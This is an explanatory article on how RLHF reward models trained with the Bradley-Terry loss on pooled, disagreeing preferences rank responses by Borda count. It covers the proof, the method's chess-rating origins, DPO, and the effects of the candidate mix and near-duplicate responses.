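# Borda count in reward models trained on preferences from different people

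## What is hidden when one reward model is trained on many people's judgements?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer, such as for deciding which of two poems is better. They ask people to compare answers, fit a scoring function called the reward model to the comparisons, and train the language model to write answers that score well. Developers usually fit one reward model to the judgements of many people who do not all agree, so fitting it also settles their disagreements. Under certain conditions, the standard method settles them by the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule, although no one chose it for this purpose.

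### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is trained on pairwise comparisons. An annotator (a person, or a model standing in for one) reads a prompt and two responses, and says which response is better. Some interfaces also ask how much better it is. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an eight-point scale for this from Anthropic's early work on Claude, but the developers reduced each answer to a binary label before training the reward model. The resulting data contain a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, but not the strength of the preference or, in the usual set-up, the identity of the annotator.

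For a fixed prompt, the reward model gives each response a a score r(a). Turning comparisons into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model, which goes back to a paper by Bradley and Terry of 1952:

probability of choosing a over b = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The probability that a wins depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. That probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when a's score is 1 higher, and 88% when it is 2 higher.

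Developers then look for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. For each comparison they compute the BTL loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

loss = log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards each other and then past each other. With only two responses, a and b, the total loss is lowest when r(a) − r(b) equals log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of judgements that favour a. If 80% of judgements favour a, this difference is about 1.39.

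Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model, called the policy at this stage, to increase the reward its responses receive, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when the penalty is weak, even a small gap between two responses' scores can shift a lot of probability from one to the other.

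This way of fitting rewards is still common, though less universal than it was. In *Lecture 8* of his 2026 course, Lambert says that almost everyone who trains on preferences reduces pairwise rankings to chosen and rejected responses for the BTL loss. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model after pretraining, uses an open BTL reward model for its RLHF stage and warns that a higher score does not always mean a better response. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model trained for the same purpose on 82,000 preference pairs.

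Other developers have moved away from scalar reward models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek dropped them for its latest series and now has a language model judge hard-to-check answers using written rubrics, which requires few human annotations. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) also uses a generative judge, on the grounds that such judges generalise better than BTL models, but the judge's training data still include human comparisons. When a program can check every answer, as in the training that *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes, no reward model is needed.

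It is harder to tell what closed laboratories do. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, which is compatible with a BTL loss but also with several alternatives. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI judgements in the newest models is unknown. The Borda result concerns the BTL loss and does not automatically apply to a judge that reasons in text, but anyone who trains such a judge on pooled comparisons still has to turn conflicting answers into one verdict.

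### Hidden context

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model. What counts as hidden therefore depends on the model's inputs. For example, a student's family income is hidden context only if she leaves it out of the prompt.

Formally, write z for the hidden context and u(a,z) for the utility of response a in context z, that is, how good the response is by the standard that applies there. Each comparison comes with its own z, drawn from some distribution, and the same z applies to both responses. In context z the outcome of comparing a with b is

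- 1 if u(a,z) > u(b,z), so that a wins
- 1/2 if the two utilities are equal
- 0 if u(a,z) < u(b,z)

The win probability p(a,b) is the average of this outcome over all z. In this model, z fully determines the outcome except when there is a tie. If p(a,b) is 70%, a is better in 70% of contexts, weighted by how often each occurs. How much better or worse a is in each context does not affect p(a,b).

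Siththaranjan and colleagues use this model to describe four familiar difficulties. The most obvious is that annotators differ. Here z is the person, u(·,z) is that person's utility function, and the pooled dataset combines everyone's judgements without recording who made each one.

Developers may also ask some annotators to judge by one criterion and others by another, as in Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness, and then train one reward model on all the judgements. In that case, z is the criterion. The criterion can also vary unintentionally, when two annotators interpret the same instructions differently.

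Annotators also have information that the reward model doesn't receive. In the paper's example, people's preferences might depend on the day of the week or the month, but the reward model receives only the text. Lambert gives a longer list of things that affect the single reward score, including the annotator's culture and the interface used for the comparison.

Finally, people make mistakes and change their minds. To represent this, let z contain a separate random number z(a) for every response, and set u(a,z) = μ(a) + z(a), where μ(a) is the person's settled opinion of a. If the random numbers are independent and all follow the same distribution, the result is the Thurstone-Mosteller model when that distribution is normal, and the BTL model when it is a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve).

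The BTL model makes narrow assumptions about hidden context, namely that every response has one true score and that the same kind of independent noise disturbs each score. A mixed population need not fit these assumptions. Suppose response a beats response b in 60% of judgements, and b beats response c in 60%. Under the BTL model, a must then beat c in 69%. But suppose 40% of annotators rank the responses c, a, b from best to worst, another 40% rank them b, c, a, and the remaining 20% rank them a, b, c. The first two figures are still 60%, but a beats c in only 20% of judgements. No set of BTL scores can reproduce these percentages, even though each annotator is consistent.

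### The Pell Grant example

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical company that builds an assistant for students applying to college and asks its customers which responses they find helpful. Some responses mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and would slightly prefer to read about something else. A low-income minority badly needs the information, because without it they may not see how they could afford college. Training on the pooled comparisons produces an assistant that mentions the grant less.

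In an invented example, 80% of the students are high-income, and for them a response without the grant is worth 1 and a response with it is worth 0. For the other 20%, the response with the grant is worth 10 and the one without it is worth 0. Average utility, the mean over hidden contexts, is then 0.2 × 10 = 2 for mentioning the grant and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for leaving it out. But the response with the grant wins only 20% of the comparisons, so its fitted reward is 1.39 points lower than the other's. Raising the 10 to 1,000 would not change the reward, because a student who needs the grant desperately and a student who is mildly curious about it give the same answer.

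The company's customers are richer than students at large, but this is only part of the problem. If the company recruited more low-income students and brought their share to 40%, the average utilities would be 4 for mentioning the grant and 0.6 for leaving it out, yet the reward would still favour leaving it out. The order would flip only if their share rose above one half. Average utility can also be disputed as a standard. It needs a scale on which one student's 10 can be compared with another's 1, and Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

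### Noise around one truth, or disagreement about values

Under the standard statistical interpretation of such data, each response has one right score, annotators are interchangeable, and when two of them disagree, at least one has made a mistake. Halpern and colleagues contrast this with value pluralism, which treats the disagreement as a fact about the population that the trained system should perhaps reflect.

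Pooled comparisons may not show whether annotators make mistakes or have different preferences. Imagine that 70% of judgements favour response a over response b. In one population, everybody thinks a is better, but each person picks the wrong response 30% of the time. In another, 70% of people firmly prefer a and 30% firmly prefer b. The pooled data look the same in both cases, so the BTL loss and the fitted gap of 0.85 points are the same too. Yet in the first population, a is the right answer for everyone, and more careful annotators would push the 70% towards 100%. In the second, more care would not change the split, and a policy that always gives a goes against the preference of 30% of people. Asking each person the same question twice would distinguish the cases, because the two answers would match 58% of the time if mistakes were independent and every time if preferences were firm.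 This check isn't possible when the dataset doesn't record who made each judgement.

There is evidence that disagreement between annotators is not just noise. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the causes of disagreement in human-labelled preference datasets into ten categories and finds that most disagreements came from factors such as underspecified tasks or the style of a response. These disagreements need not reflect different values, since two people who would agree about a clear request can disagree about a vague one if they guess differently at what the user wanted. But the finding does show that much of the variation has a structure, which is lost when all of it is treated as random error. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which divides the sources of disagreement into data, task and annotator factors, also separates systematic from random variation, because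 a model can learn only the systematic part.

If some of the disagreement is real, the fitted score no longer estimates anything that the annotators share. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that a score fitted to pooled comparisons reflects an aggregation rule, which depends on how the developers sampled the comparisons and on the label model and loss they used.

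### Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, for the BTL loss, this rule is the Borda count, under assumptions that include the reward model being able to give each response any score. In the Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, each voter ranks all m candidates in an election. A candidate gets m − 1 points from each voter who ranks it first, m − 2 from each voter who ranks it second, and so on down to 0 for last place. The candidate with the most points wins.

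Reward modelling needs a version that works from comparisons. Let the candidate distribution be the distribution from which the responses for comparison come. The Borda count BC(a) is the average win probability of a against a response drawn from it, where a draw of a itself counts as one half. When all m responses are equally likely, this is

BC(a) = (1/m) × the sum of p(a,b) over all m responses b, with p(a,a) = 1/2

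Take five annotators and three responses. Three annotators rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and two rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Points from the three | Points from the two | Total | Average win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 | (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.57 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 | (0.4 + 0.5 + 1.0) / 3 = 0.63 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 | (0.4 + 0.0 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.30 |

Both columns on the right rank B first, A second and C last. They must agree because a response earns one point from an annotator for each response that annotator places below it. In *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk on the result, Hadfield-Menell (2023) explains the rule as a count of the alternatives that each item beats. Dividing a response's total points by the number of annotators therefore gives the sum of its win probabilities against the others. Adding one half for the comparison with itself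 and dividing by m gives BC. For B, this is (7/5 + 1/2)/3 = 0.63.

In this example, B comes first even though three of the five annotators prefer A. Those three rank B directly below A, while the other two rank A last.

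## Why does the fitted reward rank responses by Borda count?

When the BTL loss is at its minimum, the total number of wins the fitted model predicts for each response equals the number it actually had. If all responses face the same opponents, those with more wins must therefore have higher scores, so the fitted reward ranks them by Borda count.

### The theorem

Fix a prompt, and write D(a) for the probability that the candidate distribution produces response a. In the general form that Halpern and colleagues give, the theorem makes three assumptions:

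- The data are unlimited, so the share of comparisons with b that a wins equals the win probability p(a,b).
- The reward is unrestricted, meaning that each response can take any score, whatever the scores of the others.
- Both responses in a comparison are independent draws from the same candidate distribution.

Suppose also that some finite set of scores minimises the BTL loss. Then, for any two responses a and b that the candidate distribution can produce,

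r(a) > r(b) exactly when BC(a) > BC(b)

The theorem assumes almost nothing about the annotators. They can disagree, make mistakes or contradict themselves, and the BTL model can be a poor description of how they choose. The proof uses only the table of win probabilities, with p(a,b) and p(b,a) adding up to 1. The assumptions about the reward model are harder to meet, since a real one learns from a limited sample and must score responses it has never seen.

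### The proof

Write σ(x) for 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the S-shaped logistic curve that the BTL model uses to turn a difference in scores into a probability. With unlimited data, the average loss is proportional to

L = − the sum over all a and b of D(a) × D(b) × p(a,b) × log σ(r(a) − r(b))

Each pair appears twice in this sum, once for the cases where a wins and once for those where b wins.

**Step 1: differentiate.** Take the comparisons between a and one other response c, and raise r(a) slightly. When a wins, the loss falls at the rate 1 − σ(r(a) − r(c)), the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome. When a loses, the loss rises at the rate σ(r(a) − r(c)). Since a wins a share p(a,c) of the time, the net rate is

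−p(a,c) × (1 − σ) + (1 − p(a,c)) × σ = σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a,c)

This is the predicted win probability minus the actual one. Over all opponents c, the derivative of L with respect to r(a) is therefore

D(a) × the sum over c of D(c) × [σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a,c)]

**Step 2: set the derivative to zero.** At the minimum it must be zero for every response. Dividing by D(a) and moving the win probabilities to the other side gives

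BC(a) = the average over c of σ(r(a) − r(c))

where c comes from the candidate distribution. A draw of a itself adds the same amount to both sides, because σ(0) is one half. The left side is the average win probability that a really has, and the right side is the one that the fitted model predicts for it. So the fitted model gets every response's average right, even if it gets individual pairs wrong.

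**Step 3: compare two responses.** Let f(t) be the average over c of σ(t − r(c)), which is the predicted average win probability of a response with score t. Each term increases with t, so f is strictly increasing. By Step 2, BC(a) = f(r(a)) and BC(b) = f(r(b)), so a has a higher score than b exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

This last step needs the third assumption. If a were mostly compared with weak responses and b mostly with strong ones, f would be different for each, and a higher score would no longer guarantee more wins.

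The theorem fixes the order of the scores but constrains their spacing less. The slope of the logistic curve is at most 1/4, so the gap between two responses' scores is at least four times the gap between their Borda counts. How much larger it is depends on all the other scores, because they determine f.

### A worked example

Suppose that 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 10% rank them C, B, A. (Siththaranjan and colleagues attach utilities to an example with these shares, to show that the Borda order can differ from the order of average utility.) Each response is equally likely to come up for comparison. The Borda counts are then

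- BC(A) = (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.567
- BC(B) = (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.600
- BC(C) = (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.333

A is the Condorcet winner, that is, a majority prefers it to each of the other responses. But B has the highest Borda count.

To find the fitted scores, set r(C) to 0. Step 2 applied to C says that A and B together must win 1.5 of their two match-ups with C, and applied to A it says that A must win 1.2 of its two match-ups:

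σ(r(A)) + σ(r(B)) = 1.5

σ(r(A) − r(B)) + σ(r(A)) = 1.2

The numerical solution is r(A) = 1.03 and r(B) = 1.17. The fitted model's predictions for the three pairs are not close to the data:

| Comparison | Actual share | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 46% |
| A beats C | 60% | 74% |
| B beats C | 90% | 76% |

The model predicts that B beats A 54% of the time, although 60% of annotators prefer A. Each prediction is wrong by 13.6 percentage points. The errors must be the same size when there are three equally likely responses, because the errors in each response's two comparisons must cancel. More data would not reduce these errors, since these are the results for unlimited data.

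Minimising the loss gets the comparison between A and B wrong, even though it decides first place, because predicting it exactly would worsen the other two predictions by more than enough to outweigh the gain. Taken alone, A's 60% against B implies a lead of 0.41 points. If a developer imposed that lead and chose the other scores to minimise the loss, the average loss per comparison would rise from 0.605 to 0.622. B's lead over C would shrink, although 90% of judgements support it, and A's lead over C would grow, although only 60% do.

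The scores also follow the Borda order after the first step of gradient descent, at least if all scores start equal and each response has its own freely adjustable score. With equal scores, every predicted win probability is one half, so the first step moves each score in proportion to BC(a) − 0.5. In the example, B rises most, A rises less and C falls.

Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem in a simulation where the responses are numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, a response's utility is the number itself. From 0.8 up, a hidden coin flip makes it either twice the number or zero. Average utility therefore rises across the whole range. The Borda count climbs to 0.9 just below 0.8 and then drops to 0.45, because a response at or above 0.8 loses to every response below that point when the coin flip makes its utility zero. The scores they learned from simulated comparisons closely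 followed the Borda count rather than average utility. This is a good test of the algebra, but a one-dimensional set of responses is much easier to fit than text.

### Infinite scores, penalties and the arbitrary constant

The theorem assumes that the loss reaches its minimum at finite rewards, which is not always true. If every annotator prefers a to b and there are no other responses, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their rewards grows, so no finite gap minimizes it.

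The fitted scores can be finite even when annotators agree unanimously on a pair. In the earlier example, where three annotators rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, nobody prefers C to B, yet the scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. C sometimes beats A, and A sometimes beats B, which limits how far B's score can rise above C's. In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford published a condition that guarantees a single best set of strengths, apart from their common scale, as Glickman explains in *Introductory note to 1928*, his commentary on an early paper about chess ratings. However one splits the players into two groups, some player in the second group must have beaten at least one player in the first.

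The condition fails for a reward model if, for example, every annotator puts a garbled response last. That response's score then heads towards minus infinity. The Borda order still holds in a sense, provided that annotators compare every pair. The responses fall into tiers. Every response in a higher tier beats every response in a lower one in all judgements, so higher tiers have higher Borda counts. Within a tier, all responses have the same record against those outside it, so their overall Borda order matches the order of their scores when only that tier is fitted.

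Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid infinite scores by adding a penalty, (λ/2) times the sum of all the squared scores, where λ is a positive number that sets its strength. They assume that every pair of different responses is equally likely. For m responses, and with constant factors absorbed into λ, the condition from Step 2 becomes

m × BC(a) = λ × r(a) + the sum over c of σ(r(a) − r(c))

The right side is again the same increasing function of r(a) for every response, so the order is still the Borda order. The paper proves this by contradiction, but the argument is essentially the one in Step 3. A large penalty pulls all the scores close to zero and makes them nearly proportional to BC(a) − 0.5.

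The equal probabilities matter because the penalty has more effect on responses that come up less often, which have fewer comparisons to counteract it. If the probabilities differ, a rare response with a positive score can end up below a common one with a slightly lower Borda count. Weighting each squared score by D(a) would remove the problem. In practice, developers more often use weight decay, which penalises the neural network's parameters instead of the scores. The theorem does not cover weight decay, which Siththaranjan and colleagues used when they trained language-model reward models.

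Without a penalty, the scores are unique only up to an added constant, because the BTL model uses only differences. In an appendix to their paper, Siththaranjan and colleagues mistakenly call the unpenalised loss strictly convex, which would mean that it has at most one minimum. They argue that the loss on each pair is strictly convex in the difference between two scores, and therefore in the scores themselves. Convexity does carry over to the scores, but strict convexity does not, because many sets of scores have the same differences. The theorem still holds, because its proof needs only that the derivatives are zero. A penalty of any strength makes the minimum unique by fixing the average score at zero. For a very small penalty, the scores in the example are about 0.29, 0.44 and −0.73.

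There is one such constant for each prompt, because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. An unrestricted reward therefore cannot be used to compare the quality of responses to different prompts.

### From chess tournaments to reward models

The mathematics comes from chess and is almost a century old. Zermelo's *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (English translation 2001), which most authors date to 1929, begins with tournaments in which each player meets every other the same number of times and the number of wins decides the ranking. But it is mainly about tournaments where some players meet more often than others, which makes counting wins unfair. Zermelo gave each player a strength u and assumed that player 1 beats player 2 with probability u₁/(u₁ + u₂). This is the BTL model, with the reward equal to the logarithm of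 the strength. He then looked for the strengths that made the actual results most probable.

Zermelo also proved that when all players play each other equally often, the fitted strengths rank them by total score. If responses are treated as players and judgements as games, the total score is the Borda count up to a constant and a scale. According to Glickman, Zermelo's proof assumes that the tournament cannot be split into tiers of the kind described above.

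According to David and Edwards (2001), in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*, statisticians overlooked Zermelo's paper until the mathematicians John Moon and Leo Moser drew their attention to it in the mid-1960s. Bradley and Terry published the same model in 1952 without citing Zermelo, and Ford re-derived the result about total scores in 1957, apparently unaware of either paper. The Elo ratings that chess federations adopted are based on the same model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects further derivations and connects the model to other rating methods, including one that Wei and Kendall developed in the 1950s.

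Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in Step 2 through Zermelo, Bradley and Terry, and Ford to later restatements by Daniels (1969), who studied round-robin tournaments, and Jech (1983), who studied incomplete ones. They write that all of these researchers assumed the win probabilities come from a BTL model. The result is unsurprising under that assumption, because if every response has a true score and annotators choose accordingly, better responses win more often and any sensible method recovers the same order.

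But the proof doesn't use that assumption. Even Zermelo's result, as Glickman describes it, concerns the strengths that best fit a given table of results, which can contain cycles or upsets that the model makes unlikely. This matters for reward models because the combined preferences of different annotators usually don't follow the BTL model. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, by Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), contains what Halpern and colleagues consider the closest statement to their own, which doesn't require the win probabilities to follow that model.

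In machine learning, Rajkumar and Agarwal explored similar links between Borda count and learning from comparisons in 2014. Siththaranjan and colleagues cite this work and note that it doesn't consider hidden context. Their own contribution is mostly an interpretation. They define p(a,b) as an average over annotators, criteria or moods, so that a fact about tournaments also describes whose preferences a reward model follows.

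One other result from the chess literature explains why the choice of the BTL model is important. In 1963, Bühlmann and Huber considered models in which the probability of winning depends on the difference between two scores. Glickman reports that they found the BTL model to be the only one of these for which ranking by total score always agrees with ranking by fitted score. The reason is visible in Step 1. If another S-shaped curve F replaces σ, the net rate for each pair becomes

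(F − p(a,c)) × F′ / (F × (1 − F))

where F′ is the slope of the curve. For the logistic curve, the slope equals F × (1 − F), so the second factor is 1 and every error counts equally. For the normal curve of the Thurstone-Mosteller model, this factor is larger for lopsided pairs than for close ones. Errors on lopsided pairs then count for more, and the predicted wins no longer have to add up to the actual ones.

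The order can change as a result. Let A beat B in 60% of judgements, A beat C in 70%, and B beat C in 89%. A has slightly more total wins than B (1.30 against 1.29), so the BTL loss puts A first. The normal curve gives extra weight to B's 89%, which puts B first. The totals are nearly tied, so this example doesn't show that the two models often rank responses differently.

### From the reward to the policy

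Users see the policy's responses, not the reward, so the next question is what happens to the Borda order in reinforcement learning. The penalty for drifting from the starting model is usually the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, multiplied by a number β that sets its weight. Write π₀(a) for the probability that the starting model gives response a, and π(a) for its probability after training. If training finds the exact optimum, then

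π(a) = π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a constant to every reward changes Z but not the policy, so the arbitrary constant in the scores does no harm here.

The ratio π(a)/π₀(a) therefore ranks responses in the same order as the reward, and so in the same order as the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues state the result in this form. Training multiplies the probability of the Borda winner by the largest factor, but that doesn't always make it the most likely response. In the running example with β = 1, if the starting model gives A, B and C one third each, the trained policy gives them 40%, 46% and 14%. If the starting model gives them 60%, 30% and 10%, the trained policy gives them 61%, 35% and 4%, so A is still the most likely even though B has gained more.

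A weaker penalty makes the difference between A and B much larger. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the policy gives B 81% of the time, A 19%, and C almost never. With the second starting model, B overtakes A and reaches 68%. As β approaches zero, B's share approaches 100% in both cases, although its reward is only 0.15 points higher than A's and a majority prefers A.

Some developers skip the reward model altogether. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they train the policy straight on the comparisons. The method turns the formula above around to express the reward in terms of the policy:

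r(a) = β × log(π(a)/π₀(a)) + a constant

It then substitutes this expression into the BTL loss, where the constant cancels, and adjusts the policy to minimize the loss. The derivation assumes that one reward function describes all annotators.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) studies DPO when the population consists of several types of user. Each type has its own reward function and chooses between responses according to its own BTL model, so p(a,b) is an average over types. The paper proves that, with unlimited data and both responses drawn from the same candidate distribution, π(a)/π₀(a) again ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count.

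Their proof sets the derivative of the DPO loss to zero and arrives at

BC(a) = the average over c of σ(β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − β log(π(c)/π₀(c)))

This is the equation from Step 2 with the policy's implied reward in place of r, and the rest of the argument is the same. A policy's probabilities must add up to 1, and rewards have no such constraint, but this doesn't change the result. The constant in the reward is arbitrary, so developers can choose it to make the probabilities add up to 1 for any finite set of scores, as long as the starting model gives every response a nonzero probability. Shirali and colleagues know of no general formula for the resulting policy when preferences differ, and the proof establishes only how the implied reward ranks responses.

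Under these ideal conditions, DPO and the two-stage method lead to the same policy. In the running example with β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, DPO would also give A 40%, B 46% and C 14%. The problem of infinite scores also affects DPO. If every annotator prefers a to b and there is no third response, the DPO loss keeps falling as the probability of b approaches zero, whatever the value of β, so the penalty does not prevent the policy from collapsing completely onto a.

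Identity preference optimization (IPO) also trains the policy directly on comparisons. It is tied even more closely to the Borda count because its objective uses the count itself, as Shirali and colleagues point out.

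## How do the choice of compared responses and the treatment of labels change the ranking?

A response's Borda count is its average win rate against other responses, so it depends on which responses those are. In the standard set-up, described in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025), developers draw both responses in a pair from the language model they are about to train. Each response is therefore scored mainly against the answers this model tends to write. Even unlimited data doesn't remove this dependence, because more comparisons only make the estimate of the same average more precise.

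### The mix of candidates

In the running example, B came first when A, B and C were equally common. If their shares of the candidate distribution are D(A), D(B) and D(C), the Borda counts of A and B are

BC(A) = 0.5 × D(A) + 0.6 × D(B) + 0.6 × D(C)

BC(B) = 0.4 × D(A) + 0.5 × D(B) + 0.9 × D(C)

Since the shares add up to 1, the difference is

BC(A) − BC(B) = 0.1 × (D(A) + D(B)) − 0.3 × D(C) = 0.1 − 0.4 × D(C)

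A majority prefers A to B, but B beats C in 90% of judgements, while A beats C in only 60%. B therefore leads only because of its comparisons with C. C never comes first, and A comes first exactly when C makes up less than a quarter of the candidates.

Now suppose the language model also writes B in slightly different words, and annotators are indifferent between the versions. If all candidates are equally likely, the counts are:

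| Candidates | Share of C | BC(A) | BC(B) | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/3 | 0.567 | 0.600 | B |
| A, C and two versions of B | 1/4 | 0.575 | 0.575 | tie |
| A, C and three versions of B | 1/5 | 0.580 | 0.560 | A |

Adding one copy of B produces a tie, and adding two puts A first, although nobody's preferences have changed. Copies of A would have the same effect, because the difference between A's and B's scores depends only on C's share of the responses. Copies of C would increase B's lead.

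For any two responses a and b, BC(a) − BC(b) is the sum over c of D(c) × (p(a,c) − p(b,c)). If a beats b and does at least as well as b against every other response, no mix of compared responses can put b ahead. This condition always holds when a single BTL model describes all the annotators and a has the higher score, or when every annotator has a consistent ranking and places a above b. But if a beats b while b does better than a against some third response, developers can put b ahead by making that third response common enough in the comparisons.

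A small change in the mix of compared responses can change which one ranks first. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of annotator, each following its own BTL model. The first type gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the second gives them 3, 9 and 4. If the first two responses are equally common, raising the third one's share from 2% to 4% moves the top rank from the second response to the first, with the switch at about 3.7%. A small change is enough because the first response wins 49.8% of its comparisons with the second, which is nearly a tie. The mix doesn't affect the average rewards of these two responses, which are 4.5 for the first and 5 for the second.

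The amount of noise in the judgements also affects the ranking. With equal shares, the first response leads. Halving every reward difference before the annotators choose causes them to make more mistakes without changing their preferences, and the second response leads again.

Shirali and colleagues also tested this on a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the answer options as responses and estimated each political group's rewards from its members' answers. When all options are equally likely to be compared, "not too likely" has the highest Borda count. Moving a fifth of the probability between options changes the winner. The respondents didn't compare the options in pairs, so the example depends on the model used to estimate the rewards, but it suggests that the effect isn't limited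 to invented numbers.

### Pairs that are not drawn independently

The theorem also requires the two responses in each pair to be drawn independently from the same distribution. Developers might instead collect comparisons in rounds, comparing each new model's answers mainly with other answers from the same model. An answer from a weak early model is then compared mostly with other weak answers, and one from a later model with stronger answers.

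Write q(a,c) for the share of comparisons that pair a with c. Setting the derivative of the BTL loss to zero now gives

the sum over c of q(a,c) × p(a,c) = the sum over c of q(a,c) × σ(r(a) − r(c))

The fitted model still predicts each response's total number of wins correctly, but the last step of the proof fails because each response faces a different mix of opponents.

Take four responses, W, X, Y and S, and suppose that annotators compare only three pairs:

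- X beats W in 80% of judgements
- S beats W in 90%
- Y beats S in 40%

With no other comparisons to fit, the scores can match all three percentages exactly. If r(W) is 0, then r(X) is 1.39, r(S) is 2.20 and r(Y) is 1.79. Y wins only 40% of its comparisons and X wins 80%, but Y ranks above X because the scores also depend on how strong their opponents are.

This is the correction that Zermelo wanted for uneven chess tournaments. It is right if one BTL model describes all the annotators, in which case Y would beat X 60% of the time. But the same three percentages could come from this population:

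- 50% rank the responses X, S, Y, W
- 30% rank them X, Y, S, W
- 10% rank them S, W, X, Y
- 10% rank them W, X, Y, S

All of these annotators prefer X to Y, yet the fitted reward ranks Y above X. If they had compared all pairs equally often, X would have come first with a Borda count of 0.80, ahead of S (0.53) and Y (0.43). Adding a few of the missing comparisons wouldn't correct the order, because the scores change only gradually as the share of those comparisons grows.

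### Near-duplicate responses

Voting theorists call extra versions of B clones. The problem is likely to arise with language models because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, they often give the same few answers in many different wordings. How many versions of an answer end up in the data depends on how developers sample and filter responses as much as on what annotators think. Developers can find and merge exact copies more easily than paraphrases.

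In 1987 the voting theorist Nicolaus Tideman proposed "independence of clones" as a requirement for voting rules: adding a copy of a candidate should not change the result. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt it to reward models. They treat each response as a point in a space, such as its embedding, the list of numbers by which a neural network represents a text. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for any set of responses and any tolerance δ above zero, there is a distance ε such that adding a new response within ε of an existing one has two results:

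- no existing response's score changes by more than δ
- the new response's score is within δ of the score of the response it resembles

Both fits use the true win probabilities, so they have no sampling error. The definition is stricter than Tideman's because all the scores, not just the winner, must stay nearly the same.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the BTL loss with the usual penalty on squared scores is not robust in this sense. In the running example, with a very small penalty, adding an exact copy of B changes the scores of A, B and C from 0.29, 0.44 and −0.73 to 0.35, 0.35 and −1.04. The distance between B and its copy is already zero, so these changes can't be reduced by making the two more similar.

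Their remedy is to give each response a weight w(a), which is the share of the whole space that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Responses in crowded regions therefore get small weights. The weighted loss is

L = − the sum over all a and b of w(a) × w(b) × p(a,b) × log σ(r(a) − r(b)) + (λ/2) × the sum over all a of w(a) × r(a)²

In the paper's illustration, the space is a unit square, and the responses at corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9,1) reduces the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. This uneven split does little harm because annotators judge the two responses almost alike. Their combined weight matters more, and it rises only from 0.375 to 0.42. The closer the copy is to the original, the smaller this rise.

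The weighted fit still ranks responses by a Borda count, with the weights in place of the candidate distribution. If A, B and C each start with a third of the weight, and a copy of B is added that takes half of B's weight, the scores of A, B and C don't change.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that their method is robust to approximate clones if each annotator follows their own BTL model and similar responses have similar rewards, meaning that the difference between an annotator's rewards for two responses is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the responses. The guarantee applies when that distance is small enough, but the proof doesn't establish how small it must be in practice, and the required distance can depend on which responses are already in the set.

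The researchers also tested the method on the prompt "Describe Paris". A small OpenAI model wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained with the standard loss scored romance highest on average with the original data, but art highest after the researchers added near-copies. With the weighted loss, the averages barely changed. Procaccia and colleagues say that real answers to this prompt might not fall into such distinct categories, and that the test doesn't show how common the problem is.

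The method also requires developers to choose a space and a distance. In the running example, A comes first under the weighted loss exactly when C's region fills less than a quarter of the space. A different embedding, or different boundaries for the same embedding, could therefore change the winner even if annotators' preferences stayed the same. For the main Paris results, the space was a cube in the embedding's many dimensions, and probably few points in it correspond to text that a person or model would write. The researchers report similar results for other choices of space in that test.

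An embedding may also place responses with opposite meanings close together, such as "Take this medicine with food" and "Don't take this medicine with food", which annotators who know the drug would judge very differently. Halpern and colleagues conclude that the weighted loss makes exact deduplication less necessary, but developers still have to decide when two responses count as close.

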